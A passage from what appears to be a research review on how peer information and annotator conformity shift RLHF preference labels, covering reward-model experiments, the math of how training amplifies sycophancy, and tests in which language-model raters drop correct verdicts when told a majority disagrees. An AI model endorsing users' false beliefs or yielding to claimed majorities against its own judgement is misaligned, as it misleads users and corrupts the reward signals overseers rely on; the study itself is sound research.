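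| PRISM (2024) | People judged replies in their own chats | Country and demographic group | No answer key, since people judged replies to their own messages | People took part individually online |
| PluriHarms (2026) | No display described | Literacy test and attention checks | One example at each end of the scale | Undocumented |

PluriHarms annotators earned $15 an hour. Ouyang et al. and Bai et al. do not report paying bonuses for agreement, but they do not rule out that annotators could lose work for disagreeing.

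The design of HH and PRISM partly protected annotators from being influenced by one another's choices. Each person judged replies to messages they had written themselves, so there was usually no earlier vote on those replies to show them.

The effect of the chat rooms is harder to assess. OpenAI's researchers used theirs to answer annotators' questions, so a reply to one person about a difficult case could have taught everyone the preferred answer. Anthropic set up its Slack channel to hear about unfair pay and other problems. Any habit its workers shared could have had a large effect on the data, because roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of it when the researchers chose whom to keep working with.

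Bai and colleagues also left out every comparison in which a worker had marked the weakest level of preference, and weighted the rest equally. If talking to coworkers made a worker slightly more confident about a close choice, that choice could go from being left out to counting in full.

Newer projects such as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* and *CoVal* took steps to keep answers independent, but these steps don't prevent people from learning what the organisers expect.

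### How annotators learn the expected answer

Companies that buy labels often mix test questions with approved answers into the ordinary work. Suppose the two replies about a sore knee are a test question and the approved answer is A, the advice to see a doctor. An annotator who picks B learns that she was wrong, and she could lose the job if she makes too many mistakes. She now knows which reply the people who wrote the answer key chose, even though she hasn't seen a vote. If the key came from a majority of earlier annotators, she knows which reply most of them chose. This gives her a reason to choose the cautious reply the next time she compares a cautious one with a detailed one.

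Quality checks don't have to reveal what other people chose. The three attention checks in PluriHarms told participants to give a rating within a certain range, such as 40 to 60. Participants had to read the instructions to pass, but the checks didn't show them what other people considered harmful. Li and colleagues excluded the eight of 108 participants who failed at least one check.

PluriHarms gave participants an example for each end of its scale, a question about the weather in Seattle for 0 and a question about how to traffic children across borders for 100. Participants had to place everything else according to their own values. Few people would dispute either example, so the examples probably influenced answers less than one from the middle of the scale, where people disagreed more, would have.

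Annotators learn more from worked examples of close cases. In an early RLHF project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues gave a labelling company written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had judged. They warned that it was "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workforce that had trained it, because a good result would show that the model had learned to please those annotators, but not that their judgements captured what the researchers cared about.

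In a calibration session, annotators compare their labels and discuss the differences. For *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026), nine annotators first marked persuasive techniques in a set of articles independently. After each round, they met to discuss why their labels differed, and the researchers revised the guidelines. They repeated this until agreement was satisfactory. This was not a preference dataset, but if one were built the same way, readers couldn't tell from the final level of agreement how much the annotators would have agreed without calibration.

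### Selecting people who agree and teaching people to agree

A project can also raise agreement by hiring people who already share its views. OpenAI's screening test checked how closely applicants matched the researchers in ranking texts and deciding which were sensitive. Ouyang and colleagues used 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. Google DeepMind did something similar for GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations. Its researchers used a "super group" of annotators who agreed closely with experts, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025).

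Selecting applicants can change a result considerably even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants generally prefer cautious replies and 40 prefer detailed ones. The researchers prefer cautious replies, so the first group agrees with them on 85% of comparisons and the second on 65%. If applicants must match the researchers on at least 15 of 20 test pairs, about 56 of the 60 who prefer caution will pass, compared with about 10 of the other 40. The share who prefer caution rises from 60% of applicants to 85% of those who pass.

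A company could get the same 85% by hiring all 100 applicants and teaching 25 of those who prefer detail to choose caution instead. The resulting datasets might look identical, but they would have different faults. The screened annotators report their preferences accurately but don't represent the applicants. The trained group includes all the applicants, but a quarter of them no longer report their original preference.

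Screening doesn't always raise agreement between annotators. A separate group that OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without giving them the test agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened annotators. This doesn't mean that screening made people disagree, because the test did not measure agreement between applicants and the two groups may have labelled different material.

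The case for shared standards is that untrained annotators make mistakes. HH annotators often preferred replies with broken web links. A rule to check links would have made them agree more and choose better. Xu and colleagues point out that clearer guidelines and better training can reduce errors caused by carelessness or misunderstood instructions. If a company wants annotators to apply its own safety rule, disagreement about what the rule means is also an error.

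However, most disagreement in preference data may reflect real differences in what people want. Xu and colleagues cite a study of two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement. The study attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases purely to error. Training that removed all disagreement would therefore also remove many real differences.

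Instructions can also tell annotators which values to put first. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked annotators to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. An annotator could prefer one reply under the first instruction and a different one under the second, so her answers would reflect OpenAI's policy as well as her own preferences.

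### How annotators change during a project

Annotators can change even if nobody corrects their answers. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, studied 25 people who labelled AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. The annotators looked for 20 techniques, such as flattery, and wrote notes on the likely consequences. Ten were psychologists or communication experts. The other 15, whom the researchers classed as non-experts, were teachers, parents and adolescents.

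Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and finally the original 30 again from scratch. After the first 30, the researchers held a calibration session to answer questions, but did not discuss specific dialogues, to avoid influencing individual judgements.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

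| Measure on the same dialogues | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Agreement among non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| Agreement among all annotators | 0.319 | 0.327 |
| Techniques per dialogue, experts | 2.06 | 2.29 |
| Techniques per dialogue, non-experts | 2.68 | 2.51 |

Experts agreed slightly more with one another at the end, while non-experts did not. The overall increase in agreement was small enough to be due to chance.

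Markiewicz and colleagues do not report how well experts agreed with non-experts, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Two experts and three non-experts labelled each dialogue, which makes one pair of experts, three pairs of non-experts and six mixed pairs. If chance agreement was similar in all of these, agreement in the mixed pairs rose only from about 0.32 to 0.33. The two groups became more alike in how many techniques they marked, but the gap between them widened in how many consequences they noted. Experts went from 2.28 to 3.27 consequences per dialogue, while non-experts stayed at about 2.5.

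Individual annotators changed their labels more than these averages suggest. The total number of technique labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average only 65% of the original labels for a technique remained after the second round. Annotators' average certainty in their answers rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5 without an increase in agreement.

The researchers argue that annotators became more competent, especially the experts. The annotators' notes grew more detailed, and AI models given the later labels performed slightly better. With 30 labelled examples, one model's overlap with the annotators' majority labels rose from 0.521 to 0.536 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the same 25 people had also labelled the test dialogues, so the improvement shows that the later labels were a better guide to the group's other labels, not necessarily that they were more accurate.

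Nobody in this study saw other annotators' labels. If a company started showing annotators their peers' choices halfway through a project and compared answers from before and after, it could mistake the effects of practice for conformity.

### Whether the answers are preferences at all

Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' answers into four kinds. Each example below comes from PRISM, where the same person rated an identical reply more than once on a 100-point scale.

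| Kind of answer | Where it comes from | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no view but has to answer | A reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
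| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the task, or the task is faulty | A reply that only repeated the user's message received 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though it may not be settled | A reply condemning anyone who leads an insurrection received 63 and 85 | Use it for training and preserve differences between people |

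They propose four tests to tell these apart. A developer can repeat a question later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or check whether someone's answers to related questions are consistent. A person with a genuine preference should usually pass. The tests would not reveal that two annotators consistently use "helpful" to mean different things, such as "informative" and "comforting".

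Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first test to PRISM. They found 44 cases in which a participant had rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points differently. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, four to be artefacts and one to be a genuine preference. These cases were selected for inconsistency, so the proportions do not mean that most PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. PRISM participants also often rated several replies side by side, and a greeting might deserve a lower score next to a better one.

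It is unclear how common such inconsistency is in PRISM, because Ghafouri and colleagues report two very different rates. Their main analysis found differences of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of very similar items, or 20%. An appendix uses the same similarity threshold but counts nearly 44,000 pairs, of which 55% were inconsistent.

PluriHarms examined three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. The same person's two harm ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One participant gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a similar request about suppressing its automatic shutdown. The rate ranged from 5% for one pair to 24% for the reactor pair, so it depends heavily on the topic and perhaps on whether participants understood the technical terms.

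Their most striking claim is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme:

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of that person's ratings in random groups of prompts

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and labelled the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They compared the results of drawing from all annotators, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half.

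The details don't fully support the headline figure of 18.6%. Compared with using all annotators, using only the more consistent half flipped the label for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half flipped it for 11. Only the two counts together, 28 of 150, come close to 18.6%. Removing inconsistent annotators therefore seems to change about 11% of labels, which is still enough to matter for a safety model.

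The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts of very different severity, so a theme such as crime can contain both mild and alarming requests. Someone who distinguishes carefully between them will have high variance within the theme and may count as inconsistent, while someone who rates every mention of crime as harmful will look consistent. This could help explain why the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. The researchers leave open whether filtering people this way would improve a reward model.

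If a change of wording or a few days' delay can move someone's rating by 30 points, seeing the percentage of others who chose an answer might do so too. The study can't show how often that would happen, because participants in neither dataset saw what others had chosen. Some participants may have been inconsistent because they weren't reading carefully, and they might also ignore a percentage.

Consistency tests can also miss conformity. Suppose an annotator always follows the majority and sees that 70% of others chose reply A. If she sees the same pair and percentage a week later, she will choose A again and pass the test. Someone who has memorised a company's approved answers would pass too.

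### What high agreement can mean

Developers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good data. It can't show by itself why people agreed. Suppose that in one project everyone answers blind and 80% of annotators prefer reply A. The chance that two randomly chosen annotators agree is:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

In another project, annotators would split evenly between A and B if they answered blind, but a worked example leads 30 in every 100 to choose A instead of B. The result is again 80 to 20, with 68% agreement, compared with 50% agreement if they had answered blind. Krippendorff's alpha is also the same for both projects because it depends only on the labels, which are identical.

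Agreement between annotators can also depend on the question. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and safety separately, and they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. When asked for one overall preference instead, they agreed 61.7% of the time. The separate questions may have spared people from deciding how much helpfulness was worth a given risk. That makes the labels easier to interpret, but it doesn't mean that the annotators' values had become more alike.

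We can't tell from the published agreement figures for InstructGPT and HH which project had more conformity. OpenAI's 72.6% for InstructGPT measures agreement between annotators, while Anthropic's figure of about 63% for HH measures agreement between workers and researchers. The tasks and instructions also differed.

Low agreement doesn't prove that people answered independently. If a company trained two teams separately and they settled on opposite answers, overall agreement would be close to 50% even though nearly everyone had conformed to their own team.

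To separate shared values from conformity, a developer needs answers from similar people who did not receive the same cues. Ouyang and colleagues came fairly close to this when they divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices correctly, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on, so the preferences weren't peculiar to a few individuals. But all five groups had passed the same test and worked on the same project, so we can't tell from this result how much of their agreement came from what OpenAI had taught them.

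## Training experiments on what shifted labels do to a model

Developers can't tell from agreement figures how much conformity a dataset contains, so they need to know how much it would affect a model trained on the data. Researchers have trained reward models on deliberately swapped labels and have worked out mathematically what happens when many labels are biased in the same direction. Nobody appears to have trained one model on blind answers and another on answers people gave after seeing a vote count. The effect of peer information on a finished model therefore still has to be inferred, although parts of that inference are simple arithmetic.

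### From a vote count to a model's replies

Suppose that 60 in 100 annotators choose reply A over reply B when they answer blind. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds:

rA − rB = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405

Suppose that showing annotators the vote count adds 0.5 to this logarithm. The gap becomes 0.905, and 71% of annotators choose A. The assumed 0.5 is somewhat larger than the experiment with sweets in a jar would suggest.

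When the developer trains the language model on these scores, the usual objective also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average score − b × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both models give every reply the same probability. The number b sets the weight of the penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution to this problem, which for two replies is:

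new odds of A over B = starting odds × exp((rA − rB) / b)

Adding 0.5 to the gap therefore multiplies the model's odds of writing A by exp(0.5/b). With a penalty weight b of 0.1, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148. The table shows the result for a model that starts out equally likely to write A or B.

| Penalty weight b | Odds multiplied by | Share of A after training on blind labels | Share of A after training on shifted labels |
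|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 60% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 69% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 98.3% | 99.99% |

When b is 1, the model copies the annotators' split. Smaller weights exaggerate it, and at 0.1 a modest majority for A makes B rare even without peer information. The factor of 148 makes little practical difference in that row because the model was already writing A nearly every time.

The shift makes much more difference when the starting model seldom writes A. Suppose A contains an unusual warning, and the starting model writes A once for every 1,000 times it writes B. With b at 0.1, training on the blind labels would raise A's share to about 5%, while training on the shifted labels would raise it to about 90%. The shift also has a large effect when annotators are closely divided. If only 45% of them preferred A when they answered blind, a model that started out writing A and B equally often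 would end up writing A 12% of the time. With the same shift of 0.5, it would write A 95% of the time.

Real training only approximates this solution. A reward model also learns from many pairs at once, so a vote count on a single pair would have little effect. The calculation applies best when vote counts repeatedly favour the same kind of reply, such as cautious medical advice, and the reward model learns to score that kind higher.

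Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the reply that people preferred. In the 60/40 example, this check can't detect the shift, because A has the higher score both before and after. A reward model that ranks A first agrees with 60% of individual blind labels, but with 71% of labels from annotators who saw the vote count. So if the test labels came from the same annotation tool as the training labels, peer information would misleadingly seem to have improved the model.

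### People who don't notice a swapped choice

A vote count is more likely to change an annotator's choice when the preference behind it is weak. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu tested how well 50 people recruited through Prolific kept track of choices they had just made. Each person read 20 pairs of chatbot replies from the test portion of Anthropic's HH dataset and chose the better reply in each pair. After half of the choices, a new page showed one reply, labeled as the person's choice, and asked for a reason. On four of these pages, the reply shown was the one the person had rejected.

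Participants failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant, asked to compare explanations of why Lucifer is called the "morning star", had chosen the reply that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The written reasons suggest that not everyone who missed a swap had accepted the new reply. Wu had AI models sort the reasons and then checked the results by hand:

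| What the participant wrote | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not their choice | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted the reply they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped reply | 21% |
| Reasons too vague to match to either reply | 35.5% |

Someone in the second row may have written from memory without rereading the page. Only the 21% clearly defended a reply they had rejected a moment earlier. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swaps in a later questionnaire, so some people may have noticed and decided not to complain.

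These swaps alone would not corrupt a real dataset, because an annotation platform records the click before it asks for a reason. Participants also saw no peer information. The experiment mainly suggests that many annotators are not strongly attached to their choices. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people who accepted a swapped choice between two faces later preferred the face they had originally rejected. If the same happened with chatbot replies, telling annotators something false about their own choices could change their later labels.

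### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Wu then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some of HH's 160,800 training pairs and trained reward models on the full set. The models had either 86 million or 2 billion parameters, and Wu repeated each condition several times. Every model then ranked the two responses in each of the same 8,552 test pairs, which kept their original labels.

As more labels were swapped at random, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies fell much faster than accuracy did. Wu estimates that swapping 16.3% of labels was enough to halve the gap in the smaller models, and 32.6% in the larger ones. The table gives results for the smaller models.

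| Labels swapped at random | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the model with no swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The Bradley–Terry formula helps to explain the slow fall. If a share p of annotators prefer A and a random share s of all labels switch sides, the new share for A is:

p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × s

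If 80% of labels favor A over B and a random 30% of all labels are switched, the share favoring A falls to 62%. A's lead in the reward model's scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49. In theory, random switching erases the lead only when it reaches half of the labels, and reverses the ranking only beyond that. Real reward models are trained on limited data, so some of their rankings reverse sooner.

In the first row, 11% of pairs reversed, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6 in every 100 pairs went from right to wrong while about 5 went from wrong to right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that almost nothing had changed, though some of these reversals might occur between any two training runs.

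Wu could detect even the 10% swaps by comparing several models trained on swapped data with several trained on unswapped data. Developers can't normally do this, because they don't have a version of the data that they know is clean. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels in HH were already wrong before the swaps, so the total error in each condition was higher than the swap rate.

Swapping the labels on close pairs did the most harm. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward signal nearly disappeared, and the smaller models ranked 40% of test pairs differently. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps changed the ranking of only 23%. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. This is somewhat surprising, because a wrong label on a clear pair differs more from the model's prediction and so carries a larger penalty in training.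 The result comes from a single dataset and needs repeating on others. If it holds up, it is worrying because peer information probably also has the most influence on close comparisons.

To test whether the damage affects the replies users see, Wu used a method called best-of-N, in which a language model writes N replies to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to select from up to 64 of them, and scored the selected replies with a reward model trained on the unswapped labels.

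Choosing replies with the unswapped model improved this score by 0.335. The improvement shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and at 50% the chosen replies were no better than random ones. Yet every reward model, even those trained on pure noise, gave its own choices higher scores as N increased. A developer relying on the noise-trained models' scores would have wrongly concluded that the replies were steadily improving. These models tended to rank replies by length.

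The final judge in this test was another reward model, not a person, and Wu did not train a language model with reinforcement learning. That training could make the damage worse, because a language model can learn to exploit errors in the reward model instead of only choosing among replies it has already written.

### Labels that shift in the same direction

Wu's random swaps and a vote count have opposite effects on the score gap. The swaps affect both sides of a comparison, whereas a vote count mostly moves people towards the leading reply.

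| What happens to 100 labels that split 60 to 40 | New split | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 to 40 | 0.405 |
| 11 switch sides at random | 58 to 42 | 0.31 |
| 30 switch sides at random | 54 to 46 | 0.16 |
| 11 switch from B to A after seeing a vote count | 71 to 29 | about 0.9 |

Eleven labels that move together widen the gap, changing it five times as much as eleven random swaps do. The warning sign in Wu's experiment was a shrinking gap, so a developer watching for it would mistake labels shifted by peers for unusually clear preferences. Wu's thresholds of 16.3% and 32.6% therefore don't show how much conformity a reward model can tolerate.

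Shapira and colleagues study labels that are biased in one direction. They ask when annotators' bias towards agreeable replies makes a trained model more sycophantic than the starting model, meaning that it endorses users' false beliefs more often. Their mathematics also applies to any other feature that some replies have and others lack.

Suppose a user mentions a false belief. Let y1 be a reply that agrees with it and y0 a reply that corrects it, each drawn as often as the starting model would write it. P(y1 ≻ y0) is the share of annotators who prefer the agreeing reply. The bias B is the average log-odds over all such pairs:

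B = average of ln[ P(y1 ≻ y0) / (1 − P(y1 ≻ y0)) ]

If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the annotators' choices, then B > 0 exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average score than correcting ones. Under light training, meaning a large b, the model agrees with the false belief more often if agreeing replies have the higher average score and less often if correcting replies do.

The condition depends on how strong preferences are as well as how many people hold them. For example, annotators might compare one correcting reply with ten equally common agreeing replies. They prefer nine of the agreeing replies to the correction by 60 to 40, but reject the tenth, which is dangerous, by 99 to 1. Overall, they choose the agreeing reply 54% of the time. But the average log-odds in favor of agreeing are (9 × 0.405 − 4.595)/10, or about −0.09, so light training would make the model agree less.

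Under heavier training, the model agrees more often when the average of exp(r/b), where r is a reply's score, is higher among agreeing replies than among correcting ones. As b gets smaller, this average depends more on the highest scores, so a few agreeing replies with very high scores can outweigh many with low scores.

The same mathematical reasoning suggests what peer information might do, although Shapira and colleagues did not show annotators any votes. If vote counts added 0.5 to the log-odds of the cautious reply in every comparison between a cautious reply and a detailed one, B for caution would rise by 0.5, and training would amplify the extra preference along with the original one. If vote counts favoured caution on some topics and detail on others, the average shift for caution could be close to zero, but the reward model might still learn an exaggerated preference on each topic.

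The researchers tested whether biased scores predict a model's behaviour. They took factual questions, added a false suggestion from the user, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a set (best-of-N selection) then made the output more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest. This supports the idea that biased scores affect behaviour, but the researchers did not trace the scores to particular annotators' labels.

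Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how real people's shifted answers affected a learned reward. But their participants shifted towards a rule for judging rather than an answer that others had given, so the size of the change is weak evidence about the effect of showing people vote counts.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts just enough from the score of every agreeing reply that training doesn't increase agreement with false beliefs. In the earlier example with replies A and B, it would subtract the entire gap of 0.905. That makes sense for false beliefs, which a model should never endorse more often just because people like agreement. But a developer correcting for peer information would want to remove only the extra 0.5 and keep the 0.405 that reflects what annotators preferred anyway, and telling the two apart requires blind answers.

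They also conjecture that people who judge replies to their own messages are more likely to share a mistake in the message than people who judge replies to someone else's, and so may prefer a reply that agrees with it. HH and PRISM annotators judged replies to their own messages, which largely kept them from seeing earlier votes. If the conjecture is right, this design may also have made the resulting reward models more sycophantic. Nobody has yet tested this directly.

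### Whether model raters avoid the problem

Developers can replace human annotators with model raters, which are AI models that give preference judgements. These models have learned from human writing, and often from human preferences, so they may still follow a majority even though they have no colleagues to impress.

Wu tested fifteen models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, on 200 pairs from HH. Each model chose a reply and explained its choice. In one condition, the next message calmly thanked the model for choosing the other reply. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some models relied on their written explanation to catch the mistake. When the models gave only a letter, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

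In another condition, the message correctly described the model's choice but called the other reply much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Among the thirteen models given a valid version of this test, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. One speaker openly asked for the change, so this figure doesn't show how a model would respond to being shown only a percentage. It does show that a model can easily be moved to drop its choice even when the message describes that choice correctly.

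Showing a model answers from invented peers is closer to showing it a vote count. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested eleven models on 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly about reasoning. The models answered first alone, then again after reading the same wrong answer from six supposed peers. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, switched to a wrong answer on 24% of the questions it had first answered correctly. The figure was 10% for the largest Llama 3.1 model and 95% for the small Qwen2-7B.

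Some models followed their peers more often when the peers had been right before. GPT-4o's figure rose to 38% when the peers had answered five earlier questions correctly before giving a wrong answer. When the peers had been wrong before but were now right, the largest Llama 3.1 model rejected their answers so often that it missed 43% of the questions it could answer alone.

After peers with a good record gave a wrong answer, asking models to double-check their answers cut Llama3-70B's error rate from 44% to 23% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 31% to 45%. Models were also asked whether they had conformed. In examples where they had changed their answers to match their peers or had fallen for a misleading discussion, Llama3-70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260.

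Two newer studies tested how a claimed majority affects models when they judge chatbot replies rather than answer reasoning questions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, used 500 pairs of replies with human preference labels and told models that most people preferred the reply the labelers had rejected. This reversed 43.6% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts, 19.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 8.8% of o4-mini's. Without the claim, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini had been almost equally accurate on these pairs, so a developer can't predict from accuracy which model will resist a majority.

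Some of those reversals may have happened by chance, because a model can give a different verdict when it sees the same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured and subtracted these chance changes in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They told raters that 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people preferred the worse of two replies. The table shows how many verdicts in 100 changed beyond chance, averaged over the four percentages.

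| Rater | Kind of rater | Verdicts changed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Older language model | 15 |
| GPT-4o | Older language model | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2026 language model | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2026 language model | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2026 language model | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2026 language model | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 language model | 6 |
| Perplexity Decider | Typed decision model | 26 |
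| Clef | Typed decision model | 27 |

The 2026 language models mostly ignored the claimed majority. In one explanation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that "popularity is not a measure of accuracy". Typed decision models, a newer kind of system, return a probability for each option without writing any text. The eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested changed from 3 to 27 verdicts per 100. Perplexity Decider and Clef are both adapted from Qwen3.8-27B, so something about the adaptation or the lack of a written explanation made them much easier to sway. Developers have a strong reason to switch to typed decision models, because the 2026 language models cost about 37 times as much to run.

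A rater's probability can also shift without changing its verdict. A claimed majority for one reply raised the probability that the typical typed decision model gave that reply by 0.10, while showing the model the same prompt twice typically changed it by 0.003. A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 would add 0.44 to the log-odds, close to the 0.5 in the worked example. If a developer used these probabilities as rewards, peer information could alter training even if no verdict changed.

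Across most of the biases that Lukassen and colleagues tested, close calls were the most likely to change. Typed decision models reversed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They asked each model 100 times to fill in a blank in a sentence, to measure how often it chose each word on its own. Then they told it that one to ten other participants had all picked the word it had chosen less often, and asked it to choose between the words.

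When the model had often written that word unprompted, it chose the word 22 percentage points more often with one invented participant and 49 points more often with ten. With ten participants, the increase was 30 points for words that the model had never written but that gave the sentence nearly the same meaning, and zero for words that gave it a very different meaning.

Gemini 3.8 Flash changed only 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance when it compared replies, but shifted by 73 points when it chose between two words it already used. Neither word is wrong, so the model can follow others without making a mistake. In the reply comparison, Lukassen and colleagues asked for an impartial judgement and supplied a majority for the worse reply. Comparing the tone of two good replies may be more like choosing a word. Model raters that resist a false majority about quality might therefore still follow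 one about style, which is what preference training mainly affects.

A developer can keep a model rater blind to other raters' votes by leaving them out of its prompt, since the model starts each new prompt with no memory of them. But the judgements of several blind model raters may not be independent. When an irrelevant cue changed one rater's verdict in Lukassen and colleagues' tests, it also changed the verdict of a rater of the other kind 27% of the time, compared with 10% when the first rater's verdict had not changed. Adding more blind model raters may therefore repeat the same mistakes.

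## Public processes for drafting AI rules and what participants saw

People who help write an AI model's rules have to read each other's proposals before voting on them, but they don't need to know how many others supported each one. A voter can get an idea she hadn't considered from reading a proposal, whereas she mostly learns what is popular from seeing a vote count.

*Collective Constitutional AI* describes the main case of developers training a model on rules that the public had voted on. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, held the vote in 2023 and published the full paper in 2024. They ran the vote on a modified version of Polis, so what voters learned about one another depended partly on how Polis works.

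### How Polis collects and displays opinions

A Polis organiser writes a prompt and can add a few seed statements, so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants vote on one statement at a time or add their own, but they can't reply to anyone else's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software then sorts people into groups:

1. The software records each "agree" as +1, each "disagree" as −1 and each "pass" as 0. If someone hasn't voted on a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote on that statement.
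2. It uses these numbers to place everyone on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together.
3. It divides people into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly.

Organisers choose how much of this participants see. They can turn the display off, show a short list of statements with a ring chart of the votes on each, or show the full map. On the full map, a participant can click on a group to read the statements that set it apart, or on a button to read what the majority thinks. Hypha describes a participant realising that the highlighted group consists of people who mostly share her opinions.

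Her position may be based on very few votes. Someone who has voted on only a few statements starts out near the centre of the map, because the software fills in averages for the rest. To correct for this, it multiplies her distance from the centre by the square root of (all statements / statements she has voted on). If she has voted on 10 of 90 statements, it places her three times as far from the centre. Small and colleagues acknowledge that this correction can be too strong early on, because Polis tends to show divisive statements first. She could therefore see herself placed firmly in a group after ten votes. If she then starts voting with that group, her later votes will seem to confirm the placement.

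Small and colleagues say they designed the map on the hypothesis that showing participants their common ground and their groups in real time would help resolve deadlocked issues. In 2021 they wrote that no study had compared the three display settings. The Computational Democracy Project, which runs Polis, still calls the benefit for consensus untested and therefore advises switching the map off if results might affect votes. The map could even increase disagreement, since charts of party opinion widened the gap between left and right in Holder and Bearfield's experiments.

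The Computational Democracy Project also suggests leaving the display on if an organisation values transparency. This conflicts with the advice about influencing votes only if the organisation has to be transparent while voting is still open. Even with the display off, voters may still see how others voted, because the organiser has a live report and, according to the project's *FAQ*, can share it with participants at any time.

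Earlier votes also affect what later participants see when there is no chart at all. Polis picks the next statement at random, but gives some statements a better chance than others. Small and colleagues give the weight as:

weight = [A × (1 − S) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

Here A is the estimated share of voters who agree with the statement, S is the share who pass, E measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map, and N is the number of votes so far. If two statements are alike except that 80% of voters agree with one and 40% with the other, the first is four times as likely to appear next. The last factor makes new statements more likely to appear. It is 9 for a statement with no votes, 2 after 15 votes and close to 1 after 40.

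A participant can't see these weights, so she doesn't learn from them what is popular. But they make her more likely to see ideas that others have liked and less likely to vote on those that others have passed over. This mainly changes which statements get votes, rather than how people answer them.

### What voters saw in *Collective Constitutional AI*

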